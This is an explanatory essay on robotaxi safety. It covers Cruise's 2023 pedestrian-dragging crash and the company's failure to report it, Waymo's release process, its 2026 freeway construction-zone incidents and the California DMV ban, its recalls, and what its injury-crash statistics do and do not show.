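The fault became apparent on the night of 2 October. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned. An empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman crossing the road ahead of them against the signal passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

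| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could meet, but did not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −0.8 | She entered the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead, and the car sped up slightly |
| 0 | The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, then ran over her |
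| +1.8 | The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second and set off again |
| +8.8 | The car came to its final stop |

The car would have avoided the second impact if it had braked as soon as the woman entered the lane. The software's worst decision came after the impact, when it classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, which is normally a sensible way to get out of traffic. The car dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, although her legs were visible to a side camera. It could have continued for 100 feet, but it stopped early because it detected that a wheel was slipping. She survived with severe injuries.

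Cruise could have prevented the dragging without better sensors. Koopman's follow-up, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, the car should wait for remote staff to confirm that it can move. Staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

The reporting failure began the same night. The remote contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise then didn't volunteer the dragging to regulators. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, called the suspension that followed "a proverbial self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

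The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information, it said. According to the California State Assembly, the suspension covered Cruise's permits to deploy cars and to test them without a driver, which put the company back at the first stage of the sequence. Cruise soon stopped all driving, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change what the software did after a collision. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

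Koopman objects that Quinn Emanuel's account gives too little weight to the engineering. Cruise's lack of complete honesty on 3 October did not cause any of the woman's injuries, and a software update could not have corrected it. But this reporting failure probably made the technical failure more dangerous to other people. The DMV needed the full story to judge the risk, and for 22 days the rest of the fleet could have repeated the same manoeuvre.

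### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published more than its competitors about how it decides that a car is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria, on subjects from cybersecurity to how the cars behave near cyclists. According to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo applies them before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle.

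Some of the evidence comes from simulation. Engineers recreate situations in which another road user causes danger, and compare the software with a model of a sober, attentive driver. Each group of scenarios has its own passing score, so a good average on merging cars can't make up for a poor result with pedestrians.

Engineers also use road data to predict how many collisions the new version will have per million miles, at each level of severity. They include near misses by simulating how those could have ended. For example, if a safety driver grabs the wheel as a cyclist swerves, they can simulate the next few seconds without the driver's help. This gives them far more evidence than actual crashes, though the result depends on how realistically the simulated cyclist behaves.

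To assess risks that are hard to count, experts rate hazards by likelihood and worst plausible harm, look for dangerous scenarios that the tests don't cover, and review individual events. For each method, a specialist writes a report on the release. A committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board, which has already approved the targets, decides on the release.

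The board can also attach conditions, such as releasing the software to part of the fleet first, capping the total mileage, dividing the miles between cities, or keeping the cars out of denser fog. A developer needs these controls when it is fairly confident but not certain.

Favarò and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one reliable number. That is a good reason to use judgement, but it makes release decisions hard for outsiders to check. Waymo didn't publish its numerical targets, and no criterion automatically takes priority, so outsiders can't tell whether a release passed easily or the board accepted a weak result because the others were strong.

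### The freeway pause

Waymo introduced freeway driving in stages. In Phoenix, its cars first drove on freeways with safety drivers, then carried employees without safety drivers, and then took paying customers (Engadget, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Public freeway rides began in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Only some riders got access at first (FOX 11, *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*).

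Waymo knew before the launch which conditions might cause trouble. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, the company's engineering director, noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Both featured in the incidents that followed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April and May | Cars entered freeway construction zones six times in Phoenix, and seven did so near San Francisco |
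| May | Waymo paused freeway rides |
| June | It recalled nearly 3,900 cars |
| July | It resumed freeway rides |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco |
| 11 November | The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |

Some Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones for two reasons, according to the June recall notice described in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. One couple told CBS News that their car sped through a construction zone with police chasing it.

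CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering construction zones even after Waymo made corrections. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will consider lifting the freeway ban.

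Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), but it continued testing with people behind the wheel. This was the right response, because the software fault also affected cars outside California, where the DMV has no authority.

Koopman welcomed the ban as firmer action than regulators had taken before, in comments quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The ban was narrower than Cruise's suspension. The DMV barred the cars only from the type of road where they were failing, so Waymo's customers could still travel on city streets.

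### Recalls and repairs

A software recall is mainly a legal notice, and the cars usually stay on the road while Waymo sends them an update. The repairs in Waymo's recalls since May 2025 have had very different results.

| Fault | Cars recalled | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting chains and gates | 1,212 in May 2025 | Update completed in December 2024 | Finished before the recall |
| Passing stopped school buses | About 3,000 in December 2025 | Update in November 2025 | Most violations came after the update |
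| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 in spring 2026 | Restrictions on the day of the first incident | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Nearly 3,900 in June 2026 | Freeway pause, then corrections | More incidents in the autumn |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 in November 2026 | Freeway pause | Repair unfinished when the recall was announced |
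| Misreading officers who direct traffic | 4,488 in November 2026 | Update completed on 6 November | Too recent to judge |

NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that the cars hit chains and gates at low speed at least seven times. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are asking whether the school bus update failed.

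The total of 4,488 comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a summary of the official filings by the motoring site AutoSpies. The article also describes the crash behind the last recall. On 8 May, an officer waved a Waymo to a stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car drove forward into another vehicle. As with Cruise, the software didn't act on something its sensors had registered moments before.

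### What 82% fewer injury crashes means

These faults have to be weighed against Waymo's very good crash record. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 human drivers would have had over the same distance. There were 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

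Waymo counts every crash that involved one of its cars and a reported injury, whoever was at fault. It takes the injury crash rate for human drivers from police records in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises that rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This adjustment is uncertain, but without it Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

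Independent researchers reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Crashes serious enough for a person to report were 68% less common overall, though only 35% less common in San Francisco. In Austin they were 4% more common, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. The institute had to rely on mileage that Waymo provided voluntarily, and other companies don't provide theirs.

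There are still important limits to the 82%:

- The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the figure doesn't show that Waymo is 82% safer than a careful one.
- Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to measure deaths separately.
- The figure combines many software versions. If a new version doubled the injury rate for 5 million miles, the overall reduction would fall by only about a third of a percentage point.
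- The comparison covers city streets and excludes freeways.

The last limit matters most here, because Waymo's good record on city streets couldn't show whether its freeway service was safe. Even if Waymo's crash figures included freeways, they would leave out the November construction-zone incidents, which involved no collisions. Driving through a work site at speed is dangerous even when the car hits nobody, so the DMV was right to act without waiting for an injury.

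### What staging achieved

Several faults became visible only as the service grew. Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones only after the service expanded to freeways, and a flood swept away an empty car in San Antonio. Early tests could have included such scenes, but only the right versions would have revealed the faults. If a car enters a closed lane once in 500,000 freeway miles, a company that tests for 50,000 miles has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen.

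Waymo narrowed its service faster in some cases than in others. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo restricted driving in bad weather on 20 April, the day of the first flood incident. It was much slower in the autumn. According to AutoSpies, there were eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo therefore kept its cars on freeways for at least three days after the highway patrol incident, and took them off freeways across the country only after California had acted. A limit set in advance, such as two closed-lane incidents in a week, would have ended the freeway service sooner.

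The July restart also needed a strict test, because Waymo could compare it with the spring's rate of 13 incidents in about two months. If the repair had not worked and the cars had driven as much as before, a month without an incident would have been extremely unlikely. If they had driven only a tenth as much, a failed repair would still have produced an incident-free month about half the time. A restart that cautious would have had to last much longer than a month to show that the repair worked.

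Releasing software to part of the fleet first gives little protection against faults like these, which were already in the cars and did no harm until the cars met certain conditions. Federal regulators estimated that every car in the flood recall had the defect. Human drivers, by contrast, differ in their weaknesses. If each driver independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a closure, three in a row would all miss it one time in a billion. But three cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, as may have happened on 5 November.

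Shared software also lets a company restrict its cars quickly. Waymo owns its fleet and could send the flood restrictions to nearly 3,800 cars in a day, whereas technicians had to repair by hand many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed. A company can use that control to reopen freeways a few at a time, beginning with stretches where no construction is planned. It would still need safety drivers to test the cars at real work sites, because a car that never encounters a closed lane provides no evidence that the software fix works.
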